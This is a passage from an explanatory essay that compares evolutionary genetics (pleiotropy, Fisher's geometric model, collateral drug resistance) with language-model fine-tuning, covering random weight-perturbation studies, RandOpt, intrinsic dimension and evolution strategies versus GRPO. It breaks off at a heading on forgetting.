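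Hermisson and McGregor (2008), in *Pleiotropic scaling and QTL data*, questioned the finding that b exceeds 0.5, because one mouse locus is a long stretch of DNA and may contain several mutations. Suppose a locus contains two mutations, each of which changes 20 traits by one unit, and 12 of those traits are the same. The locus then affects 28 traits, and its total effect is 8 if the shared effects add together. A single mutation that changed 28 traits by one unit would have a total effect of only 5.3, so the two ordinary mutations would look like one unusually strong mutation.

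In their reply, Wagner and colleagues calculated that each hidden mutation in the four most pleiotropic loci would have to affect about 19 traits, which is unlikely given how few traits the other loci affect. They acknowledged that they could not rule this explanation out and agreed that b = 0.5 was a reasonable assumption for now. The gene-deletion data from yeast avoid this problem because each strain lacks one known gene. For the cost of complexity, the exact value of b matters less than the rejection of b = 0, as the column for 100 traits shows.

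### What the counts leave out

A more serious objection is that the counts include only effects large enough to detect. Zhang reports that Wang and colleagues found that the effects of deleting a gene, across all 279 yeast traits, usually formed a bell curve centred near zero. The genes differed mainly in how wide the curve was. Suppose a trait counts as affected when it moves by more than three units. Deletions whose effects have standard deviations of 1, 1.5 and 3 units would then count as affecting about 1, 13 and 89 traits, even though each moved all 279.

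W. G. Hill and X. S. Zhang made this argument in *On the pleiotropic structure of the genotype-phenotype map and the evolvability* (2012), using models in which every gene affects every trait by varying amounts. When they applied the usual significance tests, they got results similar to the real data, including apparent modules. A detection threshold could also raise b above 0.5, because the genes that pass it on many traits have large effects.

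Zhang argues that universal pleiotropy is not a scientific hypothesis, because its supporters can always blame a missing effect on too little data. He adds that an effect too small for natural selection to act on has little evolutionary importance. Paaby and Rockman agree that the extreme version is untestable, but think a version that specifies the distribution of effects could be tested against a modular one. *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits* describes recent studies as favouring the modular view.

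Small effects are harder to dismiss in language models than in organisms, because language models have no equivalent of the threshold below which natural selection cannot act. Benchmarks can also miss these effects. One that only detects changes of two points or more would miss a half-point loss in each of several hundred abilities.

The counts also left out genes that the organism cannot live without, and Paaby and Rockman point to 1,105 of these in the yeast collection. A dead cell differs from a living one in every trait, so on their view these genes are as pleiotropic as a gene can be. Including them gives the distribution a second peak at the maximum. The worm data came from 661 genes whose silencing kills the embryo, so the median of four defects describes only the first few cell divisions. Wang and colleagues found an average of 4.6 defects per gene and considered it low, while Zou,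 Sriswasdi and colleagues (2008), in *Systematic Analysis of Pleiotropy in C. elegans Early Embryogenesis*, analysed the same screen, found seven and described pleiotropy as extensive.

Correlated traits cause the opposite error, an overcount. A mutation that lengthens both arms has arguably changed one thing, but most studies count two traits unless the correlation is perfect. Geneticists distinguish vertical pleiotropy, in which a change in one trait causes a change in another, from horizontal pleiotropy, in which a mutation affects two traits separately. The sickle-cell mutation is an example of vertical pleiotropy because it deforms red blood cells, which then block small vessels and deprive organs of blood. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* found ample evidence of both kinds in yeast.

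The effective dimension, or number of independent traits, may be very small, far below the number of traits a biologist can measure. Paaby and Rockman cite estimates of about two axes in Fisher's sense for worms, flies and cows. They also cite studies of how fast new mutations make a trait vary, which imply that roughly a tenth of all mutations affect any given trait. If so, no more than about ten traits could have entirely separate sets of mutations.

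### Few effects at home, many elsewhere

Gene deletions are drastic, and most are harmful. Kinsler, Geiler-Samerotte and Petrov (2020), in *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy*, studied beneficial mutations in yeast. An earlier experiment on limited glucose had produced hundreds of mutants that outgrew their ancestor. Each typically carried a single beneficial mutation and a DNA barcode. Kinsler and colleagues mixed the mutants with the ancestor, grew the mixture in 45 environments, and tracked the barcodes to see which mutants became more common.

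Their analysis covered 292 mutants. Of the environments, 25 were repeats of the original conditions or differed from them only slightly, and 20 differed a lot, for example by adding salt or drugs. The team did not measure any traits directly. They inferred them from the pattern of fitness, using the model

fᵢⱼ = pᵢ₁e₁ⱼ + pᵢ₂e₂ⱼ + … + pᵢₖeₖⱼ

where fᵢⱼ is the fitness of mutant i in environment j, each p is the mutant's effect on one inferred trait, and each e is how much that trait matters in that environment.

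Eight inferred traits were enough to describe the mutants' fitness in the 25 similar environments, and one of them explained 95% of the variation. The researchers tested this by building the model from 60 mutants and predicting the fitness of the other 232 in an environment they had left out. In this test, one trait explained 85% of the variation, five explained 95.1% and all eight explained 96.2%. The last three traits were real but had almost no effect on fitness in the similar environments, though they became important in some of the distant ones.

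In a hypothetical example, two mutants both score 1 on the main trait, but one scores 0 on a minor trait and the other 1. In their home environment, the main trait has a weight of 1 and the minor trait 0.01, so the mutants' fitness values are 1 and 1.01. In an environment where the weights are 0.5 and −3, their fitness values are 0.5 and −2.5.

The real mutants diverged in much the same way. The *PDE2* and *GPB2* genes restrain the same signalling pathway, and mutants with either gene disabled had similar fitness at home. Of the two, only the *PDE2* mutants did very badly in salty conditions. Mutants with a disabled *IRA1* gene were the fittest of all on limited glucose, where they beat the ancestor, but scored −4.2 per growth cycle in sodium chloride. Kinsler and colleagues call such mutations locally modular and globally pleiotropic. Their evidence is that mutants that look alike at home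 behave differently elsewhere. They note that a trade-off alone would not be enough, since one altered trait could help in one environment and hurt in another.

If fine-tuning updates resemble these mutations, tests close to the training data will understate the updates' side effects. The warm chatbots fit this pattern, since their errors rose further when users expressed sadness.

### Predicting a side effect from paired effects

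Bacteria that evolve resistance to one antibiotic may become easier or harder to kill with another. Doctors would like to pair drugs so that resistance to one brings sensitivity to the other, but repeated experiments with the same pair often give different results. Ardell and Kryazhimskiy, in *The population genetics of collateral resistance and sensitivity* (2021), attribute much of this variation to chance. They show that *E. coli* has many possible resistance mutations with different effects on resistance to the second drug, and which ones a population acquires is partly random.

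The joint distribution of fitness effects gives the probability that a new mutation changes fitness by s in the environment where the population is evolving (home) and by t in another environment (away). In fine-tuning, s corresponds to the change in the target trait and t to a side effect. Using this distribution doesn't require knowing how many traits the organism has.

The average side effect follows from Kimura's result that a beneficial mutation takes over a population with probability of about 2s. A mutation that helps twice as much at home is twice as likely to win, so we weight each mutation's away effect by its home effect. Among the mutations that take over one at a time, the average away effect is

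E[st]/E[s] = E[t] + Cov(s, t)/E[s]

where the averages on both sides run over new mutations that are beneficial at home. Consider three equally common mutations in bacteria that are evolving in drug A:

| Mutation | Effect in drug A (s) | Effect in drug B (t) | Chance of being the next to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1% | +3% | 1/9 |
| 2 | +2% | +1% | 2/9 |
| 3 | +6% | −2% | 6/9 |

Bacteria that evolve in drug A become more sensitive to drug B on average, even though two of the three mutations help in B and the plain average of t is +0.67%. This is because the mutation that helps most in A is the one that hurts in B. The covariance of s and t is −4.33 and the average of s is 3, so the expected effect in B of the mutation that spreads is 0.67 − 1.44 = −0.78%. Still, one population in three will take up mutation 1 or 2 next and become more resistant to B.

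The average winner gains 4.56% in drug A, so each 1% gained in A comes with a loss of about 0.17% in B. This ratio holds only while the distribution stays the same. Ardell and Kryazhimskiy acknowledge that the distribution changes as a population evolves, so they confine their theory to short periods.

Gradient descent leads to an expression of the same form, though the comparison is an inference and not theirs. Let hᵢ be the rate at which the target score rises with weight i, and aᵢ the rate at which some other score rises with it. A small training step moves each weight by ηhᵢ, so the other score changes by about

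η Σ hᵢaᵢ

The product of the home and away effects appears in bacteria because a mutation that helps more at home is more likely to take over the population, and in a model because a weight that helps the target more moves further. In both cases, the average side effect depends on how home and away effects vary together, not on the number of traits.

An evolving population acquires a few mutations by chance, while a gradient step updates all the weights at once, so fine-tuning should vary less between runs than evolution does. Soubki and colleagues found that runs with identical rewards still varied.

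### Trade-off or decay

A population can lose an ability without any trade-off. Bacteria that live on one sugar for thousands of generations have no use for the enzymes that digest others. A mutation that breaks such an enzyme has s = 0 and a negative t. Selection in the home environment neither favours nor removes it, so it can spread by chance. Weighting by s does not cover this case because it gives the mutation zero weight.

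Decay by chance is slow because neutral mutations become fixed in a population at the rate they arise in a single individual, whatever the population's size. If one individual in 100,000 acquires an enzyme-breaking mutation each generation, such a mutation becomes fixed about once in 100,000 generations.

Losses from a trade-off appear alongside gains in the home environment and stop when adaptation stops. Losses from decay continue at a steady pace and are faster in strains with higher mutation rates. The yeast studied by Kinsler and colleagues are a fairly clear case of trade-off. Most had only one beneficial mutation and no time to accumulate others, so the mutation that helped on glucose must usually have been the one that hurt in salt.

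Forgetting in a language model could also be either a trade-off or something closer to decay. If it is a trade-off, forgetting should grow in step with progress on the target. If it is closer to decay, it should continue when training goes on after the target score has levelled off. Gradient descent does not move a weight that has no effect on the training loss, so decay would need another cause, possibly the noise from training on small random batches or the common practice of shrinking all weights slightly at each step. Trade-offs and decay could both occur in one run, and measuring only at the end of training would not separate them.

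### When the optimum moves

With a moving optimum, organisms with more traits adapt through larger steps. One reason is that Matuszewski and colleagues assumed a fixed effect per trait, the b = 0.5 case, so mutations in complex organisms have larger total effects. A second reason is probably that helpful mutations are rarer when there are many traits, so the population falls further behind the optimum, where a larger step can still be an improvement.

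Which mutations succeed also depends on how fast the optimum moves. A single number, γ, combines this speed with the population's ability to adapt. It is high when the environment changes fast relative to the supply of useful mutations. When γ is low, the shape of the fitness surface largely determines which mutations succeed. When γ is high, the population adapts through whatever useful mutations arise, so successful mutations look much like new ones. Since new mutations have effects in all directions, successful mutations should have more side effects when γ is high.

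Repeatedly retraining a model on new rules or facts is closer to this moving case than fine-tuning it once on a fixed dataset.

### Comparisons across animals and genes

If complex organisms have more traits and the effect per trait does not shrink, a random mutation should do more harm in them. Another theory holds that complex organisms have highly connected networks that buffer the damage, so a mutation should do less harm. In *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals*, Lin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) compared 11 species and subspecies using DNA sequences from wild populations. Their method relies on harmful variants staying rarer than neutral ones.

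In mammals, between 22% and 47% of mutations that alter a protein reduced fitness by 1% or more, compared with 0% to 5.4% in insects and birds. This agrees with Fisher's model, but the study only compared its estimates with the model's predictions and did not fit the model to the data. Mammals also tend to have smaller populations, which could have the same effect. Population size cannot be the whole explanation, because the median mutation was about four times as harmful in the mice as in the collared flycatchers, even though the mice had a larger long-term population. But it is not obvious how a mouse is more complex than a flycatcher. Lin and colleagues found some support for a link with genome size and body mass, neither of which is a count of traits.

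Yıldırım and James (2026), in *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects*, compared genes within each species and compared the species with each other. They used thousands of features of each gene in mice, fruit flies and yeast to estimate how harmful its mutations are, then grouped similar genes. They used how active a gene is and how many connections it has with other genes as a proxy for pleiotropy. As genes came under stronger constraint, mutations in the active, well-connected ones did more harm, and the harm varied less between mutations.

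Fisher's model matched these differences between genes better than the differences between species. Adaptation was slower in more complex species, as Orr predicted. Within a genome, though, it tended to be fastest in genes under intermediate constraint, which resembles the hump that appears when b is above 0.5. Yıldırım and James conclude that a gene's complexity is more informative than that of the whole organism. The equivalent for fine-tuning would be the number of independent behaviours that an update can affect, which need not grow with model size.

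## Random changes to trained weights, from a digit classifier to 32 billion parameters

Researchers can do an experiment like the yeast gene deletions on a neural network by adding random noise to its weights, testing it again and repeating this hundreds of times. Because these changes are random, Fisher's formula should apply directly. If larger models have more independent abilities to damage, the chance that a change helps should fall with model size, but it rose in language models of up to 32 billion parameters.

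### A network that learns hidden digits

In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) applied John Gillespie and Orr's later version of Fisher's model to a network with 9,854 weights that recognizes handwritten digits. They hid some of the ten digits during a first round of training and then revealed them. Revealing a digit resembles a sudden change in an organism's environment, because weights that were close to the best for the old task are now some distance from the best for the new one.

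The researchers moved the weights in random directions at three stages and checked whether the network improved. About half of the steps helped before any training, and none helped at the optimum. Some steps helped again when the hidden digits appeared, in a pattern that Kucharavy and colleagues say matches Orr's model.

Fisher's formula gives the same sequence, since the chance that a change helps is near one half far from the optimum and zero at the optimum. However, two of the three results would hold on almost any smooth landscape, because no step can improve on an optimum and a small random step on a smooth slope is as likely to go up as down. Only the result from the start of transfer tests the formula itself, and for that result the researchers compared their plot with one of Orr's without estimating n, the number of traits.

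They also trained the network by random search, trying 20 random steps per round and following a simple greedy rule. Accuracy passed 60% after 800 rounds. Random search can make progress because a step only has to point slightly uphill. By their calculation, a random step has almost no chance of landing within 30 degrees of the gradient once a network has more than about a hundred weights. With 9,854 weights, the best of 20 random steps typically lies about 89 degrees from the gradient, and it still improves the network. Pairs of helpful steps were also nearly perpendicular, and a statistical test could not distinguish them from random pairs.

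### Density rises with model size

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, ran a much larger version of the experiment on Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, at sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They added to every weight a random number drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 0.001. They then measured the solution density, which is the probability that a perturbed model beats the original by at least a margin m:

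δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here ε is the noise added to the weights θ, and s is the score on a task. With m = 0, a perturbed model that only matches the original counts as a success. For 500 perturbations of each model, the densities at m = 0 were:

| Task | 0.5 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics in words) | 0% | 64% |
| Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target) | 8% | 60% |

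Density rose steadily between these sizes, and the share of perturbations that gained at least five points rose too. A programming error had given weight matrices of the same shape the same noise, but this probably matters little. When Gan and Isola repeated a related test on Countdown with independent noise, accuracy was 55.6%, compared with 54.0% with shared noise.

The comparison disadvantages the large models more than it appears to, because equal noise on each of N weights produces a total step about σ√N long. That step is about 22 for the smallest model and 179 for the largest, which is eight times as long. If nothing else in Fisher's formula had changed, this increase would have cut an 8% chance of a benefit to practically zero.

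The densities for the largest model also exceed one half, the upper limit in Fisher's formula. One reason may be that Gan and Isola counted ties with the original model as successes. They also sampled each token according to its probability, so even an unchanged model's score would vary slightly between runs. A perturbation with no real effect would then match or beat the original in at least half of all tests. The figures of 60% and 64% may therefore show mainly that the noise did the largest model little harm. The rise in five-point gains is better evidence of real improvement, because it excludes ties.

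Applying Fisher's formula to Gan and Isola's densities is an inference, and they interpret the result differently. They describe small models as sitting on a local peak of accuracy and large ones as sitting in a valley surrounded by higher ground. More than half of all steps from a valley can lead upward. They compare the large models' surroundings to a thicket, dense with variants that are expert at some task. They also draw a parallel with the Baldwin effect, the idea that evolution favours starting points from which an individual can learn quickly.

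### Specialists or chance

If noise improves a model's arithmetic, what does it do to the model's chemistry? Gan and Isola scored 500 perturbations of each model on seven tasks. Four were mathematical, and the others covered programming, putting the sentences of a story in order and classifying chemical reactions. They ranked the perturbations on each task, calculated the correlation between every pair of rankings, and defined spectral discordance as

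D = 1 − (average correlation between tasks)

D is 0 if all tasks rank the perturbations identically and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. With seven tasks, its maximum is 1.17, when the rankings conflict as much as possible. D rose steadily with model size. Gan and Isola conclude that the perturbations are specialists, which improve performance on some tasks and reduce it on others, and that larger models have more varied specialists near their weights.

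Higher discordance (D) in larger models is compatible with milder side effects, because D measures how differently two tasks rank the perturbations, not how much harm the perturbations do. When the two rankings are independent, the covariance term in Ardell and Kryazhimskiy's formula for side effects is close to zero. The perturbation that scores best on arithmetic then has, on average, the same effect on chemistry as a random one. A random perturbation usually damages a small model, but it may do very little damage to the 32-billion-parameter model, where most random perturbations did at least as well as the original model on two of the tasks.

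D could also rise without any increase in specialization. Strong noise can damage a small model so badly that it fails every task, which makes the rankings agree. As such failures become rarer in larger models, the rankings should agree less. If the real effects of noise also shrink as models grow, the rankings will depend more on chance differences between test scores, which are unrelated from task to task. Some specialization seems to be real, since Gan and Isola found groups of perturbations that led to good scores in mathematics and poor scores in chemistry. All seven tasks measure capabilities, so the experiment doesn't show how random noise affects refusals or values.

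### Where the gains from guessing come from

Gan and Isola turned their finding into a training method called RandOpt. It generates up to 5,000 random perturbations, scores each on 200 example questions, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers to each new question by vote. RandOpt raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on Countdown from 10.8% to 63.6%, and it matched or beat reinforcement learning in most of their comparisons. Gan and Isola took these results as further evidence that experts are common near the original weights.

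Part of the gain came from better answer formatting. Gan and Isola analysed a 3-billion-parameter model's answers on GSM8K, where its final score was 86.7%. Of that score, 19.0 points came from problems the model had already solved but had answered in a format that the automatic checker rejected. Another 12.3 points came from problems it had previously got wrong, and it lost 0.7 points on problems it had previously got right.

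In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* and tested how much of the noise was necessary. A language model is a stack of similar layers, called decoder blocks. Adding noise to one block of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, recovered much of the gain on Countdown, and later blocks worked best. Within the first block, adding noise to a single component recovered at least 85% of the gain.

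They then left the weights alone altogether. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Dufour and colleagues drew a random number for each token, added it to that token's score at every step, and treated each set of random numbers as one member of the ensemble. They also tried plain voting, in which the unmodified model answers each question 50 times with some randomness and the most common answer wins. The accuracies of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, in per cent, were:

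| Task | Original model | Noise in all weights | Noise in output scores | Plain voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 63.3 | 74.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 38.0 | 46.2 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.4 | 73.2 | 74.4 |

A stricter comparison used Gan and Isola's own code and equal numbers of perturbations. Adding noise to the weights and adding noise to the output scores worked equally well, within statistical error, on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Each method did better on three of the other six.

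Voting can achieve this because the wrong votes are split among many answers. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, fifty votes will almost always produce the right answer. On GSM8K, none of the smallest Qwen model's 500 perturbations matched the original, yet RandOpt raised accuracy from 39.9% to 54.1%. Most of the voting models were probably less accurate than the original. When Dufour and colleagues ran the same model, RandOpt reached 55.3% and plain voting 57.7%. Gan and Isola had reported only 41.0% for plain voting, which made RandOpt look much stronger by comparison.

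Choosing the best perturbations helps in weaker models, where answers from unselected perturbations are too unreliable for a vote. But the chosen perturbations are hardly experts. On Countdown, the best of OLMo's perturbations gained 11 points on the 200 questions used to choose it but only 2.4 on new ones. On 200 new questions, a sample of the selected perturbations averaged 69.7%, against 69.4% for random ones and 67.7% for the original model.

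These results weaken RandOpt's success as evidence for nearby experts, because a method that never changes the weights works just as well. They do not affect the density measurements, which involve no voting or selection. Dufour and colleagues agree that there may be useful structure near the original weights. Their language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters, while Gan and Isola's go up to 32 billion.

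Some of their data even support a high density. Randomly perturbed versions of OLMo scored on average 1.7 points higher than the original. When the team added noise to one of five matrices in the first block, between 92% and 98% of the variants beat the original on the selection questions. But every variant was compared with the same baseline score, so if that score was slightly low by chance, nearly all of them could look like improvements. Results were less encouraging in image recognition, where adding noise to all the weights of a 6.7-billion-parameter vision network improved its accuracy on the hardest groups of images by at most one point, compared with 5 to 6 points for adding noise to the output scores.

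Dufour and colleagues also found that noise of this strength has an almost linear effect on a model's output scores. They predicted each perturbed model's scores by assuming that the scores change in proportion to the change in the weights. This correctly predicted 89.7% of the cases in which the noise changed the model's preferred next token when σ was 0.001, and 47.2% when σ was 0.004. At the noise level of the density measurements, a random change to billions of weights therefore has about the same effect as a small random shift in the outputs.

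### Wide and narrow targets

A third account attributes the density of experts to the size of the target. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (November 2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue that fine-tuning mostly switches on abilities that a model already has. Their evidence comes from a very restricted form of fine-tuning that adds one vector, the same for every input, to the model's internal representation at each layer. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this method averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models.

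Gröger and colleagues then tested how precise the push has to be. For nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or returning the last word of the input, a typical push kept at least half its benefit when they scaled it to anywhere from 0.61 to 1.86 times its trained length, or when they rotated it by up to 50 degrees. They call the set of pushes that still work an actualizing region, and propose that random noise produces an expert when it lands in such a region.

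To test this, they made 300 random perturbations of each model, kept the 20 that did best on one set of questions and checked how many still beat the original on another set. In the 8 models where this search found experts for any of the nine behaviours, the number of experts rose with the size of the region (rank correlation 0.43). Across all 18 models, the search found at least one expert for 17% of the model-behaviour pairs in the widest quarter of regions and for none in the narrowest quarter.

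The correlation is moderate, and even the widest regions usually contained no expert. Random noise is also very unlikely to land within 50 degrees of a trained push. In a representation 4,000 numbers wide, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.016 with a given direction, while 50 degrees corresponds to an overlap of 0.64, about 40 times larger. It is more plausible that noise leaning slightly toward the trained push improves the behaviour slightly, which would be enough because an expert in this test only has to beat the original. Neither version explains by itself why density rises with model size.

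On GSM8K, the same search found experts in 12 of the 18 models, but on average only 20% of the selected perturbations still beat the original model on new questions. This fits the overfitting that Dufour and colleagues observed. The rate is lower than the results from Gan and Isola's largest model would suggest, but six of the seven model families that Gröger and colleagues tested go no higher than about 8 billion parameters.

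### How a random step can help among billions of weights

Random noise could hardly ever help if every weight counted as a trait in Fisher's formula, but work on fine-tuning had already suggested that far fewer directions matter. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many adjustable numbers a model needs to learn a new task. They wrote the weights as

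θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the pretrained model, z is a short list of d numbers and P is a fixed random projection that spreads those numbers over all the weights. They trained only z, and looked for the smallest d that achieved 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, for example, the threshold was 76.5%. This value of d is the task's intrinsic dimension.

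They measured it in BERT and RoBERTa, two early families of language models, on one task that asks whether two sentences are paraphrases and another that asks whether two questions mean the same:

| Model | Paraphrases | Matching questions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

Geometry suggests why about 200 numbers were enough to teach a task to a model with hundreds of millions of weights. In three dimensions, a random line nearly always meets a given plane but nearly always misses another line. Likewise, a random 200-dimensional slice of the space of weights will usually miss a single best point. It is likely to meet the set of good solutions only if that set extends in all but about 200 directions. Fisher's model has one optimum in a space where every direction matters, whereas a fine-tuning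 task seems to have a large, nearly flat region of acceptable weights.

Aghajanyan and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension fell on all six tasks they tracked as pretraining progressed, and that it was higher for harder tasks. The link with difficulty agrees with Le Nagard and colleagues' finding that n in small evolved networks varied more with task difficulty than with network size. Larger models also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions, but this comparison used existing models that differed in training method as well as size, because training a controlled series would have cost too much.

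Intrinsic dimension describes only the target trait. It is low when many different updates would achieve the goal, which makes the target easy to reach but doesn't limit how many other traits each update disturbs. Those side effects depend on the curvature of the loss on the other tasks.

Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, apply a similar idea to random noise. They propose that a task's score curves sharply in only k directions and hardly at all in the rest, and that k does not grow in proportion to the number of weights. Whether noise ε helps then depends only on its movement in those k directions:

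P(improvement) = P(Uᵀε ∈ A)

Here U picks out the k directions and A is the set of movements within them that raise the score. Because each weight receives the same amount of noise, adding a billion flat directions leaves this probability unchanged. The step is longer in a large model, but nearly all of the extra length lies in directions that don't affect the score.

The same reasoning explains why tests find no clustering. Dufour and colleagues compared the directions of OLMo's 50 best perturbations and found them as close to perpendicular as random pairs. Kucharavy and colleagues had found the same in their classifier. If every successful perturbation moved twice as far as usual along one crucial direction out of 7 billion, the average overlap between two of them would rise by less than one part in a billion, which is too little for such a test to detect.

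Liang and colleagues tested their proposal on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 240 perturbations per setting. They calculated the expected gain from the best of N perturbations and found that it levelled off at an N of around 30 to 40 for every model size. With small enough noise, the best of 30 improved on the original model at every size. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the best of 30 random scores lies about two standard deviations above the average even if none of the differences is real, and the curve levels off in that case too. Direct measurements of curvature would be more convincing. Liang and colleagues report indirect ones, which suggest that curvature becomes more concentrated as models grow, but they do not claim that larger models have fewer important directions.

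Their other evidence comes from long training runs, in which the reward often rises, peaks and then falls even though no settings change. They attribute this to training quickly climbing the few sharply curved directions while noise slowly builds up along the many flat ones. They illustrate it with a model of 128 directions, 16 with a curvature of 1 and 112 with a curvature of 0.05. Its effective dimension is about 29 by Tenaillon's formula.

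For a single random step in this model, the 16 sharp directions account for about three quarters of the expected harm. Over a long run, noise drifts further in the flat directions because less curvature pulls it back. The equations of Liang and colleagues imply that every direction eventually contributes about the same loss, so the 112 flat directions then account for about seven eighths of the total. The number of directions that matter thus depends on how long noise has been accumulating. This accumulation could therefore cause forgetting by decay instead of by trade-off.

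Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning can move the weights along sensitive directions that a random update almost always misses, so training may still cause serious side effects in a model that tolerates random noise.

### Low dimension or distance from the optimum

Fisher's formula allows two explanations for a high density. The noise may touch few directions that matter, or the model may start far from the best weights for the task. To separate them, let g be the gradient of the score and C its curvature, counted as positive where the score falls away on both sides. Noise of strength σ changes the score by about

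gᵀε − ½εᵀCε

The gradient term averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ|g|. The curvature term averages −½σ²Tr(C), where Tr(C) is the sum of the curvatures, and it varies little if the effective dimension is in the hundreds or more. The chance of improvement is then about

P = 1 − Φ(σTr(C)/(2|g|))

which reduces to Fisher's formula when all directions have the same curvature. Low-dimensional curvature makes Tr(C) small, while a distant optimum makes |g| large. Either raises the density. To exceed one half, Tr(C) has to be negative, as it would be in the valley that Gan and Isola describe.

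A random change can improve a model on a task only if the model is not already at its best on it. Gan and Isola demonstrated this with a small network that predicts how a curve continues, which they tested on straight lines. Without pretraining, no nearby weights gave good predictions. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and steps, many randomly perturbed networks continued the line better than the original did. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect and noise could not improve it. General pretraining is a compromise between many tasks, so it probably leaves a language model some way from the optimum for each. The answers that failed only on format are an example, because a small change in behavior was enough to correct them.

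Lower sensitivity is a better candidate than distance for explaining why density rises with size. On GSM8K, the original Qwen models scored 39.9%, 58.8% and 79.8% at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Random noise improved the larger models more often even though they had less room for improvement, which distance does not easily explain. If lower sensitivity were the only cause, the sum of the curvatures would have to shrink as models grow, even though the largest model has 64 times as many weights as the smallest.

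In the formula, density also depends on the noise level σ. As the noise weakens, the chance of improvement approaches one half in every model. A σ of 0.001 may simply be strong noise for a model with half a billion parameters and weak noise for one with 32 billion. Liang and colleagues found improvements in the smallest model with a σ of 0.0003, which is consistent with this, although they took the best of 30.

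Low sensitivity alone would make noise harmless but not useful. In Kucharavy and colleagues' experiments, networks that had reached flatter regions handled corrupted images better but learned the hidden digits no faster. Measuring the average change in score and its spread would separate the two effects in language models, since the average depends on Tr(C) and the spread on |g|. Gan and Isola plotted the full distributions, which had longer tails for the smaller models. But they expressed each change as a percentage of the model's original accuracy, which exaggerates changes in models that start low, so the plots cannot show how much either effect contributes.

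## Update size and forgetting: evolution strategies compared with reinforcement learning

Adding random noise once to a large trained model does little harm. Evolution strategies add some noise at every step, and over hundreds of steps it moves the weights far from their starting values. Reinforcement learning can reach similar scores on the same tasks while moving the weights about a hundredth as far. In some experiments evolution strategies cause more forgetting, but the gap is far smaller than the factor of thousands we would expect if forgetting depended only on the square of the distance moved.

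### One step of each method

Evolution strategies need no gradient. Each step makes M copies of the model, usually about 30, and adds different random noise εᵢ, multiplied by a scale σ, to the weights of each copy. Every copy answers the training questions and earns a reward. The algorithm converts the rewards to z-scores Zᵢ by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. It then discards the copies and moves the original weights by

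Δθ = (α/M) Σ Zᵢεᵢ

where α is the step size. A copy that scored one standard deviation above average pulls the weights toward its noise, and a copy that scored one below pushes them away from its noise equally hard.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, compares several answers by one model to the same question instead of comparing models. If the model writes four answers and one is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer's z-score, or advantage, is 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.58. GRPO follows the gradient that makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable. It also limits how much one update can change those probabilities.

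### Why evolution strategies move so far

Almost all the movement in an evolution-strategies step is useless for the task. Dailey and colleagues divide the step into a part along the reward's gradient, which is useful, and a part perpendicular to it. In the simplest case, where the reward rises linearly and the scores contain no error, the part along the gradient averages α and the perpendicular part is about α√(N/M), where N is the number of weights and M is the number of model copies averaged in each step. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the perpendicular part is about 15,000 times as large as the useful part. For a single random step in Fisher's model, the ratio is about √N because there are no copies to average.

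Over many steps, the useful movements add up while the sideways ones form a random walk. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) show in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* that when the reward is flat, the squared norm of the total update after T steps averages α²TN/M, where α is the learning rate, N is the number of weights and M is the number of copies. For Qwen3-4B, with 4.02 billion weights, a learning rate of 0.00075 and 30 copies, this gives a norm of 86.8 after 100 steps. They measured 87.3. GRPO's update on the same task had a norm of 1.0.

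We can estimate the harm from this walk by putting its squared norm into the formula of Springer and colleagues for the average harm of a random update:

α²T Tr(F)/(2M)

The number of weights cancels out, as it does for noise of a fixed strength per weight, leaving only Tr(F), the sum of the curvatures. Harm should double when the number of steps doubles and halve when the number of copies doubles. This is an inference from combining the two results, and it covers only the random part of the update.

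Larger models can be trained with fewer copies, but this may cause more random harm even when the reward barely changes. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5 models on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. After 300 updates, training with 16 copies gave nearly the same reward as training with 64 for the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, while the half-billion-parameter model needed 32. By the formula, halving the number of copies doubles the random harm.

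### How much the models forget

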